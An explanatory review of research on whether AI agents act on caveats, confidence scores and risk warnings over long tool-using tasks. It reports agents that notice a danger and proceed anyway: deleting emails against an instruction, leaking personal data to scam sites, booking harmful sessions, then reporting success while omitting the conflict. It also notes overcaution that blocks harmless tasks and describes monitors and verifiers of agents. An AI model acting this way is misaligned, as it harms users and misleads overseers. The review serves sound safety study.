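# Whether AI agents and their users act on uncertainty caveats and reliability warnings in long tasks

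## Caveats, warnings and reliance in agentic work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent searches the web, runs programs and uses the output to choose its next step, sometimes for hours, so later work depends on earlier results. Many results come with caveats or warnings. For example, a web page may mark a number as provisional, a program may attach a score of 0.6 to its answer, or a developer may warn that a product makes mistakes. These statements matter only if a later step, another agent or a person acts on them.

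Research on whether AI agents and their users act on caveats and warnings in long tasks is new. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most work on uncertainty in language models still deals with single answers to single questions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) assembled a core set of 120 papers for *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found hardly any work on agents from before 2024.

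### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a report on the European heat pump market. Early on, a web search returns a page that gives last year's sales as €14 billion, with the note "figure unconfirmed".

The model reaches the web only through the software around it, called the harness. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text and, if needed, a structured request for a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result (the tool return) to the history, and sends the history to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, and that last message, the closing report, goes to the user.

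Oh and colleagues write the same loop as a formula:

Aᵢ ~ P( · | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁)

An agent samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the record of the task so far, the state of the surrounding system, and the latest observation. A caveat such as "figure unconfirmed" can therefore influence the thirtieth page of a market report only if those words are still in the record or changed something there earlier.

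A model accepts a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which for many current models is about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). When the history nears that limit, the harness compacts it, usually by asking the model for a summary that then replaces the history. Most agents keep the full transcript in storage but do not work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, condensing an 800,000-token history into a fresh 100,000-token summary for every question the user asks would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Each later summary therefore builds on the earlier ones. If the first summary of the heat-pump work includes only "European sales: €14 billion", without the note, the agent will not see the note again unless it happens to reopen the page.

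Uncertainty can also be lost at a handoff, where one agent or role passes work to the next through a summary, plan or structured record. The research agent might send its figures to a second agent that builds a forecast. If the table it sends has only a column for the year and one for sales, there is no place for the note. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" more broadly, for any transfer of an earlier result into a later decision. They argue that when a result is passed on without its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise. An earlier position paper by the same group, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), names the effect. An agent that wavered between two figures will fill in the same cell as an agent that was sure of one, so an uncertain figure can look like a checked one. The argument is a persuasive account of the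 mechanism, though the paper's main experiment used a single small model.

### Caveats, scores, warnings and conditions

"Figure unconfirmed" is a caveat, a statement that a claim or result may be wrong, incomplete or limited in scope. A confidence signal is a number, label or phrase stating how likely an output is to be right, such as "0.6" or "low". It fits into a table more easily than a caveat does, but at a price that Shi and colleagues point out: a bare score omits the alternatives that a later step would need in order to revise the answer. (An agent that reads "0.6" beside the €14 billion does not learn that a trade association put the figure at nine.)

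A reliability warning concerns a source, tool or system in general. For example, Tirmazi and colleagues report that after compaction, OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows a notice that accuracy may drop in long conversations and after repeated summaries. A binding condition is a requirement that must be met before an action is allowed, such as "do not publish any sales figure until I have approved it."

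The same words can serve more than one of these roles. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, distinguish diagnostic signals, which warn of likely error, from signals that directly control what happens next. The note controls the next action if the harness blocks unconfirmed figures from the market report, but if the note is only in the context window, the model may give it any weight or none.

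Most experiments on long tasks test conditions that the agent must obey. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to leave a user's emails alone until told to act, and after compaction it deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracks requirements to stop through handoffs, where a summary can turn a requirement into a mere caveat. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares prohibitions with positive instructions as a conversation grows. Researchers probably choose such cases because it is easy to check whether the agent obeyed, for example by seeing whether an email was deleted. Responses to a caveat are harder to judge because no single one is right. The agent may look for a second source, give a range, drop the figure, or use it and mention the doubt.

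Findings about instructions such as "do not delete until I confirm" apply only by inference to caveats such as "this figure may be wrong". The inference is plausible because both are short strings of text that pass through the same summaries, but caveats could fare worse or better than instructions, and only tests with caveats can settle which. Harness builders already try to protect the user's rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the prompt for each summary included an explicit request for the user's constraints, and the models still dropped many of them. The prompt included no comparable request for the caveats of web pages, which suggests that caveats fare worse. On the other hand, an agent can reopen a web page and find the caveat again, whereas an instruction that the user typed in passing may exist only in the conversation.

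### Five steps from a warning to the user

For the note on heat-pump sales to do its job, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone or something produces the warning.
2. The system transmits it to the point where a decision depends on it.
3. The agent or person deciding notices it.
4. It changes an action.
5. Whatever doubt remains reaches the user.

In the example, the page's editor supplied the warning, but when the source is a language model, there is often no warning to pass on. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies that found models favour decisive answers over hedged ones. One of these studies measured an average stated confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of the explanation behind the answer. Some systems return a confidence score to the agent at each step to make up for the missing warnings.

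Compaction, handoffs and the deleted inbox all belong to the second step. The third step is harder to observe. A note may be in the context window along with thousands of other lines and several competing demands, so its presence there is weak evidence that it influenced the model. Researchers look for traces of the note in the model's written reasoning, or for a change in what the model does.

An agent may notice a problem and still not act on it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what search tools, code executors and other agents sent back, and recorded how often the false content ended up in the final answer. In the runs where two Qwen models repeated a false calculation, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time, although nobody had warned them. Across the search and calculation runs in which agents adopted false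 content, only 4.2% of final answers contained a warning. When a warning does reach a person, that person must still notice it and act on it. Studies of hedged answers, disclaimers and permission prompts examine how people respond.

A fix has to address the step where a caveat is lost or ignored. Xia and colleagues argue that human governance outside a system cannot restore a signal that was lost between two of its components. A manager who reads "European sales were €14 billion" has no reason to suspect that the figure once came with a note. By the same logic, wording a caveat more emphatically doesn't help if the summary leaves it out, and even a perfect summary is no use if the model reads the caveat and carries on anyway.

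### What length does to a caveat

If a caveat survives each handoff with probability 0.9 and the losses are independent, it survives n handoffs with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 after five, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. For a caveat to have a 90% chance of surviving five handoffs, each handoff would have to preserve it about 98% of the time.

The independence condition matters, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed. But if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, they succeed together half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, they never do. Similarly, suppose each of five handoffs would drop a tenth of the original caveats. If every handoff would drop the same tenth (long ones, say, or ones in footnotes), the first removes them all and 0.9 of the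 caveats survive all five handoffs. If each drops a different tenth, only half survive. The true figure lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

Measurements on rules suggest that some of this clustering occurs. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating and found that, on average, 0.92 of them were missing from the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth. If rules had been lost independently at the initial rate, 2.92 would have been missing by then. One likely reason for the difference is that the average combines very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The assumption of 0.9 is also not especially pessimistic, since 81% of users' constraints in real coding sessions remained in the next summary.

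### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means acting on a wrong output when the available evidence called for checking or rejecting it. An agent overrelies if it prints the incorrect €14 billion figure as settled when the page carried the note and another source gave €9 billion. If nothing on the page or elsewhere suggested that the figure was wrong, printing it is an error but not overreliance.

Yang and colleagues found that agents across 14 models carried plausible false search results into their answers 68.0% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show how much of this reliance is misplaced, because people give agents search tools to supply information the model lacks. But on questions that a model answered correctly without any tool, the false result still displaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. Some of these changes are sensible, since a model's information about who holds an office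 may be out of date, but the rate stayed above half even for facts that never change.

A confidence signal also needs calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. Of a hundred figures marked 70%, about seventy should be correct. The signal must also rank good results above bad ones. If 70% of all figures in the market report are right, an agent that writes "70%" beside every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing which to check. Oh and colleagues tested how well three common measures rank results on customer-service tasks in retail and telecoms, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, both since superseded. The chance that a measure ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5.

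Whether a warning does anything can be put as a quantity, the warning effect:

warning effect = (rate of acting on unflagged content) − (rate of acting on flagged content of the same kind)

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and measured how often six models adopted the results in their answers. On average, the models adopted 75.4% of results without a label, 74.9% of those labelled "High" and 70.3% of those labelled "Low". The warning effect, measured against no label, was 5.1 percentage points, and the difference between the two labels was 4.6 points. The second comparison is cleaner because only the labelled runs included an instruction to consider the labels. Every model adopted fewer results under "Low" than under "High", so the effect looks real, but it is small.

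Agents can also heed warnings too much, so an effect of 100 points would not be the goal. An agent that stopped at every "estimated" or "provisional" would finish the market report late and discard many correct figures. Yang and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they told models to compare tool returns with their own knowledge. Adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy on correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. If avoiding a false answer is worth as much as keeping a right one, the instruction helps overall only when roughly 30% or more of search results are false. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of false search results to 70.0% and left accuracy on correct ones at 94.2%, though the extra calls would take time.

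## Confidence scores returned to the agent at each step

Yang and colleagues labeled false search results "Low", but the labels had little effect on agents. The best evidence that agents can use a signal of doubt comes from a different setup, where each tool result includes a score for the agent's own last action.

The agent can supply the confidence score itself. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the agent states its confidence and its reasons at every step, and both stay in the history so the agent can read them at later steps. This helps only if the agent has some idea of when it is wrong, and often it doesn't. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) therefore take the score from a second model.

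### How a second model scores a tool call

A language model writes one token at a time, and each time it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Companies that sell access to leading models usually hide these probabilities, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them. An open-weight model can also compute its own probabilities for text that another model wrote.

Zhao and colleagues run a second, open-weight model, usually Qwen3-32B, beside the agent. It reads the agent's context, the tool descriptions and the call that the agent proposes. For example, a user might ask for heat-pump sales in Austria, and the agent might propose a database query with the country set to "Australia". The researchers can ask the second model whether the call is correct and use the probability it gives to "yes" as the score. Alternatively, they can have it compute the probability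 of each value in the call.

Some values look probable whatever the user asked for, so one version of the score corrects for that:

score = log P(value | context with the request) − log P(value | context without the request)

If the second model gives "Austria" a probability of 0.6 with the request in its input and 0.02 without it, the score is log(0.6/0.02), or about 3.4. A default setting that is equally probable either way scores zero. The yes-or-no answer is better at catching calls that are wrong as a whole, while the value-by-value scores more reliably catch a single wrong entry in an otherwise plausible call. Zhao and colleagues get their most dependable score by combining the two.

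They judge a score by its AUROC, the ranking measure that Oh and colleagues also used. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct action above every wrong one gets 1. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the second model's score had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the acting model's own stated confidence. The acting model, which the paper calls A1, was one of two sizes of a widely used commercial model that the paper does not name.

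That gap is the most favourable case, and Zhao and colleagues obtained it with a large open-weight model as the scorer rather than a cheap one. With a cheap scorer, the advantage over stated confidence was only 0.022, pooled over five sets of tool-use tasks. For A2, the other size of the commercial model, the two methods scored about the same on tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps (0.919 and 0.914).

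A test on one model, Qwen3-32B, helps explain why the method works. Zhao and colleagues had the model judge the same calls in two ways, by stating a confidence from 0 to 100 and by answering yes or no. The probability behind the yes-or-no answer beat the stated number by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets, so the stated number evidently leaves out some of the model's uncertainty.

### Whether agents use the score or just look again

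Zhao and colleagues tested whether the scores changed A2's behaviour by appending them to the real tool returns and letting A2 choose its next step. They used two benchmarks. In NL2BASH the agent answers questions about files by writing shell commands, and in AppWorld it writes code that operates the simulated apps. The table gives the share of tasks that A2 completed.

| What came with each tool return | NL2BASH (193 tasks) | AppWorld (417 tasks) |
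|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, without a number | 38.9% | not tested |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| The combined confidence score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

The scores raised success rates by 11.9 percentage points on NL2BASH and 13.7 on AppWorld. The random numbers test whether a score helps simply by prompting the agent to recheck its work, since they also prompt a recheck but carry no information. On NL2BASH, the real scores beat the random numbers by 7.8 points, with 19 tasks succeeding only with the real scores and 4 only with the random numbers. On AppWorld, 46 tasks succeeded only with the real scores and 44 only with the random numbers, so the 13.7-point gain is not evidence that the agent used the information in the scores.

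Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the way errors show up. Failing code in AppWorld usually produces an error message, which the agent reads anyway. In a set of published NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps returned output with no error text. For example, a command that should count every spreadsheet but skips the subfolders still returns a plausible number. The AppWorld scores, averaged over a run, also ranked successes against failures no better than chance (0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.64 on NL2BASH), so AppWorld couldn't show whether an agent would heed a good score.

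The 7.8 points are still not a pure measure of heeding, because A2 may have reacted to the difference in how the real and random scores were distributed. The real scores clustered around 0.64, while the random ones were spread evenly and fell below 0.10 on 9% of steps. Shuffled real scores would make a better control. Zhao and colleagues used them in a separate experiment, in which A1 and A2 reviewed calls they had already made. On single calls that the agents could not check, they made more successful corrections when each score was attached to its own call than when the scores were shuffled. The scores did not help when the agents could recompute a result or reread the tool's output.

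One paper, using an anonymous model, provides decent evidence that at least one agent can use a score's content. The paper limits its claims to actions that a reader can judge from the request and the call. A well-formed search for European heat-pump sales would score high even if the page it returned gave a wrong figure, so this kind of score can catch the agent's own mistakes but can't replace the note "figure unconfirmed".

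### Whether doubt midway predicts failure

Scoring a single call is easier than forecasting whether a long task will succeed. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on research tasks. Five open-weight models, each with a search engine and a page reader, answered questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web), its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

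At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all had AUROCs of 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help.

Li, Yu and colleagues explain this by the way agents search. In one run, the question concerned a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for "ambassador", then "Nobel Prize", then both together, and its confidence fell from 70 to 55. At the next step it reached the right person's Wikipedia page, and its confidence rose to 85. The early scores were for searches that the agent then abandoned. In 87% of BrowseComp runs, the agent announced at least one such change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before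 the last change, confidence was barely correlated with success (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5.

The wording of the question does not seem to explain the pattern. In the main experiment, the prompt asked how likely the next action was to return useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. But two other prompts that did ask about the final answer gave the same pattern, at least for one model on two of the benchmarks.

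Changes of direction are probably only part of the explanation. The steps after the last change also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence, and the check for question difficulty doesn't remove that effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 37% of runs contained a detectable change, but confidence midway through a run was a weak guide there too.

The task matters a good deal. On Terminal-Bench, where agents run command-line commands that alter files, three models had halfway AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents there changed direction less often, perhaps because earlier commands had already committed them to an approach.

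The strong result at the last step also doesn't hold everywhere. Lin and colleagues ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values near chance, 0.485 and 0.523, for one model's stated confidence on airline and retail service tasks.

#### RUPA's claim of earlier detection

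Ma, Cao and colleagues propose a method called RUPA, which they say detects failures earlier than existing methods. It links each step to earlier steps that it repeats, continues or responds to, and passes doubt along the links. With the default settings, the risk at step t is

Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ

U is the uncertainty of the current step, G is a weighted average of the risk at linked earlier steps (with a penalty if the current step has drifted from the task), and m is an average over the whole history that gives older steps less weight. Links lose a fifth of their weight with each step of age. Link strength is 0.95 when the current step repeats an earlier action, 0.85 when it follows an error or an empty result, and 0.45 when it tries an alternative. The risk from a failed search therefore counts for more if the agent repeats the search than if it tries something else.

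Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open-weight models on customer service, Terminal-Bench and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. On complete runs, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, ranging from 0.577 to 0.861. The evidence for early detection is more limited, consisting of curves for one model, MiniMax-M2.7, on GAIA and Terminal-Bench. In those curves, RUPA outperformed the other methods when all were given only part of a run. Even on complete runs, its AUROC for that model was only 0.736 and 0.690 on those two benchmarks.

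The two papers conflict less than their claims suggest. RUPA can outperform other methods early on and still forecast poorly. One of its two early tests was on Terminal-Bench, where *Last Step Matters* also found midway confidence informative. RUPA also uses evidence that a stated confidence may omit, such as error messages and repeated actions. When Li, Yu and colleagues used another model to check BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches, that model's AUROC at the halfway point was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's confidence. GAIA is the closest of RUPA's benchmarks to deep research, but one model's curves there are too little evidence to overturn the results of five models on three benchmarks. Testing RUPA on BrowseComp would help resolve the disagreement.

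*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also supports watching what agents do. Across 2,183 runs on web tasks with five models, a measure combining loops, errors and inconsistent decisions reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.85, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for stated confidence. However, these scores are for detecting that a run has already gone wrong, which is easier than predicting that it will. A judge model marked the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and steps before it counted as on track even if the run later failed.

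In open-ended research, an agent's stated confidence partway through a task is a weak reason to interrupt it, and a string of failed searches is a better one.

### What makes a score worth acting on

A confidence score that hardly varies is of little use. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B gave the maximum score at 86% of steps when asked for its confidence. Even an informative score helps only if the response to it does more good than harm.

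Suppose a harness interrupts every run that a score flags. If a share q of the flagged runs would have failed, and the interruption rescues a share r of those and ruins a share d of the others, success among flagged runs changes by

q × r − (1 − q) × d

In *Last Step Matters*, 62% of runs failed. Of the runs with a confidence score below 80 at the halfway point, 68% failed, so flagging them would be hardly better than flagging runs at random. Of those below 80 at the end, 95% failed. If a flag rescued 20% of the runs that would otherwise fail and spoiled 30% of those that would otherwise succeed, flagging at the halfway point would add 4 successes per hundred flagged runs, and flagging at the end would add 17.5.

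Interrupting an agent can harm a run that would have succeeded. Li, Duan and colleagues took 1,864 runs by Gemma and a Qwen model on a household text game, a shopping site and AppWorld. At every step before the last, they tried each of four kinds of help, such as a prompt to reflect or an action written by a stronger model, and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, interrupting a successful run at a random step lowered its average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

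Uncertainty was also a poor predictor of when help would work. For every measure, the median correlation between its ranking of the steps in a failed run and the benefit of helping at each step was 0.15 or lower. In runs that could still be saved, help worked best in the middle rather than at the first error that a judge identified, which tended to fall in the last third.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that even perfect prediction of failure would raise success by at most 4 to 8 points in its tests. A perfect predictor never disturbs a healthy run, so the gain must be small because interruptions rescue few failing ones. Gains can be larger in other settings, as Li, Duan and colleagues found with a monitor trained on measured outcomes and capped in how often it disturbed successful runs. When it could return to an earlier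 step after a run had finished, the Qwen model's success rose from 52.5% to 78.4% in the household game, but only from 65.5% to 66.5% on AppWorld. The monitor needs a costly set of reruns for each new agent and task.

In research tasks, it seems better to let the agent finish before acting on low confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes that when the agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold during a task, the harness show the agent its own concerns and prompt it to retry the step. Li, Yu and colleagues compared this with letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, with the previous answer marked as probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for two models on all three benchmarks, in a similar number of steps.

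A harness can also act on a score itself instead of leaving that to the agent. Ma and colleagues had agents propose several actions at each step, and the harness ran the one with the lowest RUPA risk. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate was 21.3% with this rule and 10.5% when the harness chose among the proposals at random.

Restarting suits web searches because they leave nothing to undo. If the agent is about to email the market report to a client, the score has to arrive before the tool runs, and the harness has to be able to hold the call. Scoring need not add much delay, since the smaller of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen scorers took about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call. In their tests, accepting only the highest-scoring half of tool calls raised accuracy among the accepted calls by 5 points on one benchmark and 16 on another, though the other half would still need handling.

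## Agents that recognise a risk and proceed

Agents can ignore their own doubts. Yang and colleagues' agents questioned a false calculation and then repeated it. In other experiments, where mistakes were more serious, agents recognised a risk and still deleted files, paid strangers or handed over passwords.

### One risk, three tests

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether agents know about a risk and whether they act on that knowledge. They ran several agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, so that mistakes have no real consequences. They kept 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a nearly full disk might delete files without checking whether they matter. The researchers then turned each run into three tests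 of the same risk and gave them to nine models.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as a pass | Average pass rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | Calling it risky | 99.3% | 98.5–99.7% |
| Identification | The full record of the run | Calling it risky | 78.2% | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | The record up to the point just before the risky action | Continuing in a fully safe way | 13.3% | 4.9–25.6% |

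Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, classified 88.4% of the recorded runs as risky but continued safely in only 18.3% of them. The other models were Claude 3 Opus, three versions of GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V2.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. The more capable models in this group did not have a smaller gap between identifying risks and acting safely.

The fall from 78% to 13% probably overstates the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. All 328 cases are risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The execution test was also stricter, because a judge model graded each continuation from 0 to 3 for safety and only a 3 counted as a pass. Tang and colleagues had also picked the cases because an agent had already gone wrong in them, which makes low scores on the execution test more likely.

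### Asking the same model a different question

The remedy provides better evidence that the models had usable knowledge. Before the agent's proposed action runs, one step condenses the history into a short description, because the models were best at judging those. A second copy of the same model then reads the description and judges whether the action is risky. If so, the agent receives the criticism and proposes something else.

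Averaged over eight models, this raised the share of fully safe continuations from 14.0% to 69.3%. Continuations that were less than fully safe fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, a reduction of about 64%. Tang and colleagues report a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. On their own, written safety guidelines in the agent's prompt raised the share of fully safe continuations to 45.3%, more than half of the improvement. The verifier made the most difference for GPT-4o-mini, which reached 26.8% with the guidelines and 71.6% with the verifier.

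The verifier is the same model as the agent, so it has no extra knowledge, but its task is easier. The agent is looking for the next step in freeing disk space, and the danger of deleting the wrong file is one of many things it could consider. The verifier only has to judge whether a particular deletion is risky. Its objection also concerns one specific action and arrives while the agent can still change it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, but it does rule out the simpler explanation that the verifier just blocked actions it objected to. The process ended after the last permitted round of criticism even if the verifier still objected, and a single round gave most of the benefit.

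The test included no safe cases, so it did not measure how often the verifier would object to harmless actions. With the verifier, the agents' helpfulness scores were about the same as with the safety guidelines (1.45 and 1.52 out of 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but this is reassuring only for tasks that contain a risk.

### Personal data on scam websites

In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a user profile with a social security number, a payment card and a password, and sent them to 91 scam websites they had built for the study. They tested four models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) with four prompts, in about 7,500 sessions. One prompt gave no guidance, one added a line about privacy, and one added a phishing checklist. The strongest prompt told the agent to stop before every submission and assess whether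 the site was safe.

Agents sent such critical data to the scam site in 72.7% of sessions with no guidance and in 49.4% with the strongest prompt. This drop of 23.3 percentage points was smaller than the 30 points the team had decided before the runs to treat as sufficient. Llama 4 Scout's behaviour barely changed with any of the prompts.

A judge model then marked the sessions in which the agent's reasoning had called the site suspicious. Under the strongest prompt, agents submitted critical data in 35.9% of those sessions, compared with 66.1% of sessions without stated suspicion. The 30.2-point difference shows that suspicious agents leaked data considerably less often. The project's web page presents it as a sign of how badly noticing a risk fails to prevent leaks, but the evidence of that failure is that suspicious agents still leaked data in 35.9% of sessions.

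Even that figure may include doubts that came too late to help. The paper's title adapts a message from Llama 4 Scout, which submitted a social security number and card details and wrote that it strongly suspected a scam only afterwards, when signing off. Sessions like this show a failure to notice the risk in time more than a failure to act on it.

Roy and colleagues also describe transcripts in which agents explained why a site looked wrong and then found a reason to continue. Some said they had done their due diligence. Others pointed out that the page looked like a real bank's login page, or that the form was labelled secure, although the scammer controls both the page's appearance and the label. Urgency cues such as countdown timers, a standard tactic against people, made no detectable difference.

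### A similar test on models from 2026

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with newer models. It uses 363 scam websites rebuilt from reported cases, each with a clear warning sign before the last step, and 53 legitimate sites. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental. Across six models, the agents completed the fraudulent transaction in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of runs.

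In 220 of the 492 runs that ended this way (45%), the agent had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a deposit that would go to a private individual and, according to the site, would not count towards the rent, but paid it anyway.

The newer agents went ahead in 28% of scams that required a payment, but in only 2% of those that required credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Roy and colleagues used different sites and tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't measure progress directly, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest some progress.

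When the researchers instead asked the same agents whether each site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. This comparison is stronger than Tang and colleagues' because it includes legitimate sites, and the models mistook at most 9% of those for scams. But Wu and colleagues point out that asking directly prompts the agent to look for a scam. A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent had recognised the same danger while trying to book a rental.

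### Blind goal-directedness

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader tendency in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers, from Microsoft, Nvidia and the University of California, Riverside, call it blind goal-directedness and define it as "a bias to pursue goals regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability, or context".

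The study used 90 tasks of three kinds. In some, a harmless request becomes harmful once the agent sees the material, such as a request to post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Others leave out a detail, so the agent has to ask, check or guess. The rest are contradictory or impossible. Across nine models, a judge model classified 80.8% of runs as showing blindly goal-directed intentions, and agents fully carried them out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of such intentions (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 the highest (95.5%). Two small models completed few of the harmful actions, mainly because they were bad at operating the computer.

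These rates aren't estimates of how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. Not all the failures involve a recognised risk, either. In some transcripts the agent considered where to click and which shortcut to use, but never considered whether to act at all. Shayegani and colleagues call this execution-first bias.

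In two other patterns, the agent recognises the risk and proceeds. In what the paper calls thought–action disconnect, the agent states the danger and acts against its own advice. One agent was asked to protect confidential files with a setting that would open them to everyone. It wrote that the setting was insecure and named a safer one, but applied the insecure one anyway. In request-primacy, the agent gives the user's request as its reason for going ahead. Another agent noted that a requested disk partition was unsafe and far larger than the disk, then tried to create it because the user had asked. The paper gives examples of these patterns but no counts, so their share of the failures is unknown.

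The researchers also tested two cautionary prompts. One told agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, and the other added an instruction to pause and reflect before each step. With the second prompt, the rate of blindly goal-directed intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Most other models improved less, and one small Qwen model got slightly worse. The prompts also made thought–action disconnect more noticeable, because agents described the danger more fully and sometimes still went ahead.

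### The same warning in two places

In the tests so far, an agent could often find the danger on a single page. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the evidence of danger between pages. In one example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The client's record states that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and the session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page contains a warning about the booking, so the agent has to combine the two to recognise the risk.

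Ten configurations of general-purpose models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made harmful bookings in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without extended reasoning and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the conflict, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The same sentence stopped agents far less often when they read it in a colleague's email.

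Many of the agents identified the conflict themselves and stated it in their reasoning before confirming the booking. This happened in 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one version of DeepSeek's model, and in 50% to 69% of those by the other reasoning models that the researchers checked. The agents then reported success without mentioning the conflict.

The leading proprietary models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better, making harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. Some of this safety came from doing less work, since three of the five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the tasks in which the booking was harmless. GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting had the best balance, with 3.6% harmful bookings and 83.6% of the harmless tasks completed. For the strongest models, excessive caution may now be as much of a problem as ignoring danger.

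As a control, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits. They found that facts on the screen generally had a weak influence on actions, though safety facts had somewhat more influence than budget facts. A caveat such as "figure unconfirmed" is neither kind of fact, but it looks more like an ordinary fact than a danger to a person, so agents may give it even less weight than the warnings in these experiments.

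### Why agents proceed

Agents may learn during training to proceed despite risks they recognise. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) observes that training for computer use centres on finishing tasks and includes little supervision of how agents handle risk. Tang and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly uses conversations and carries over poorly to tool use. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

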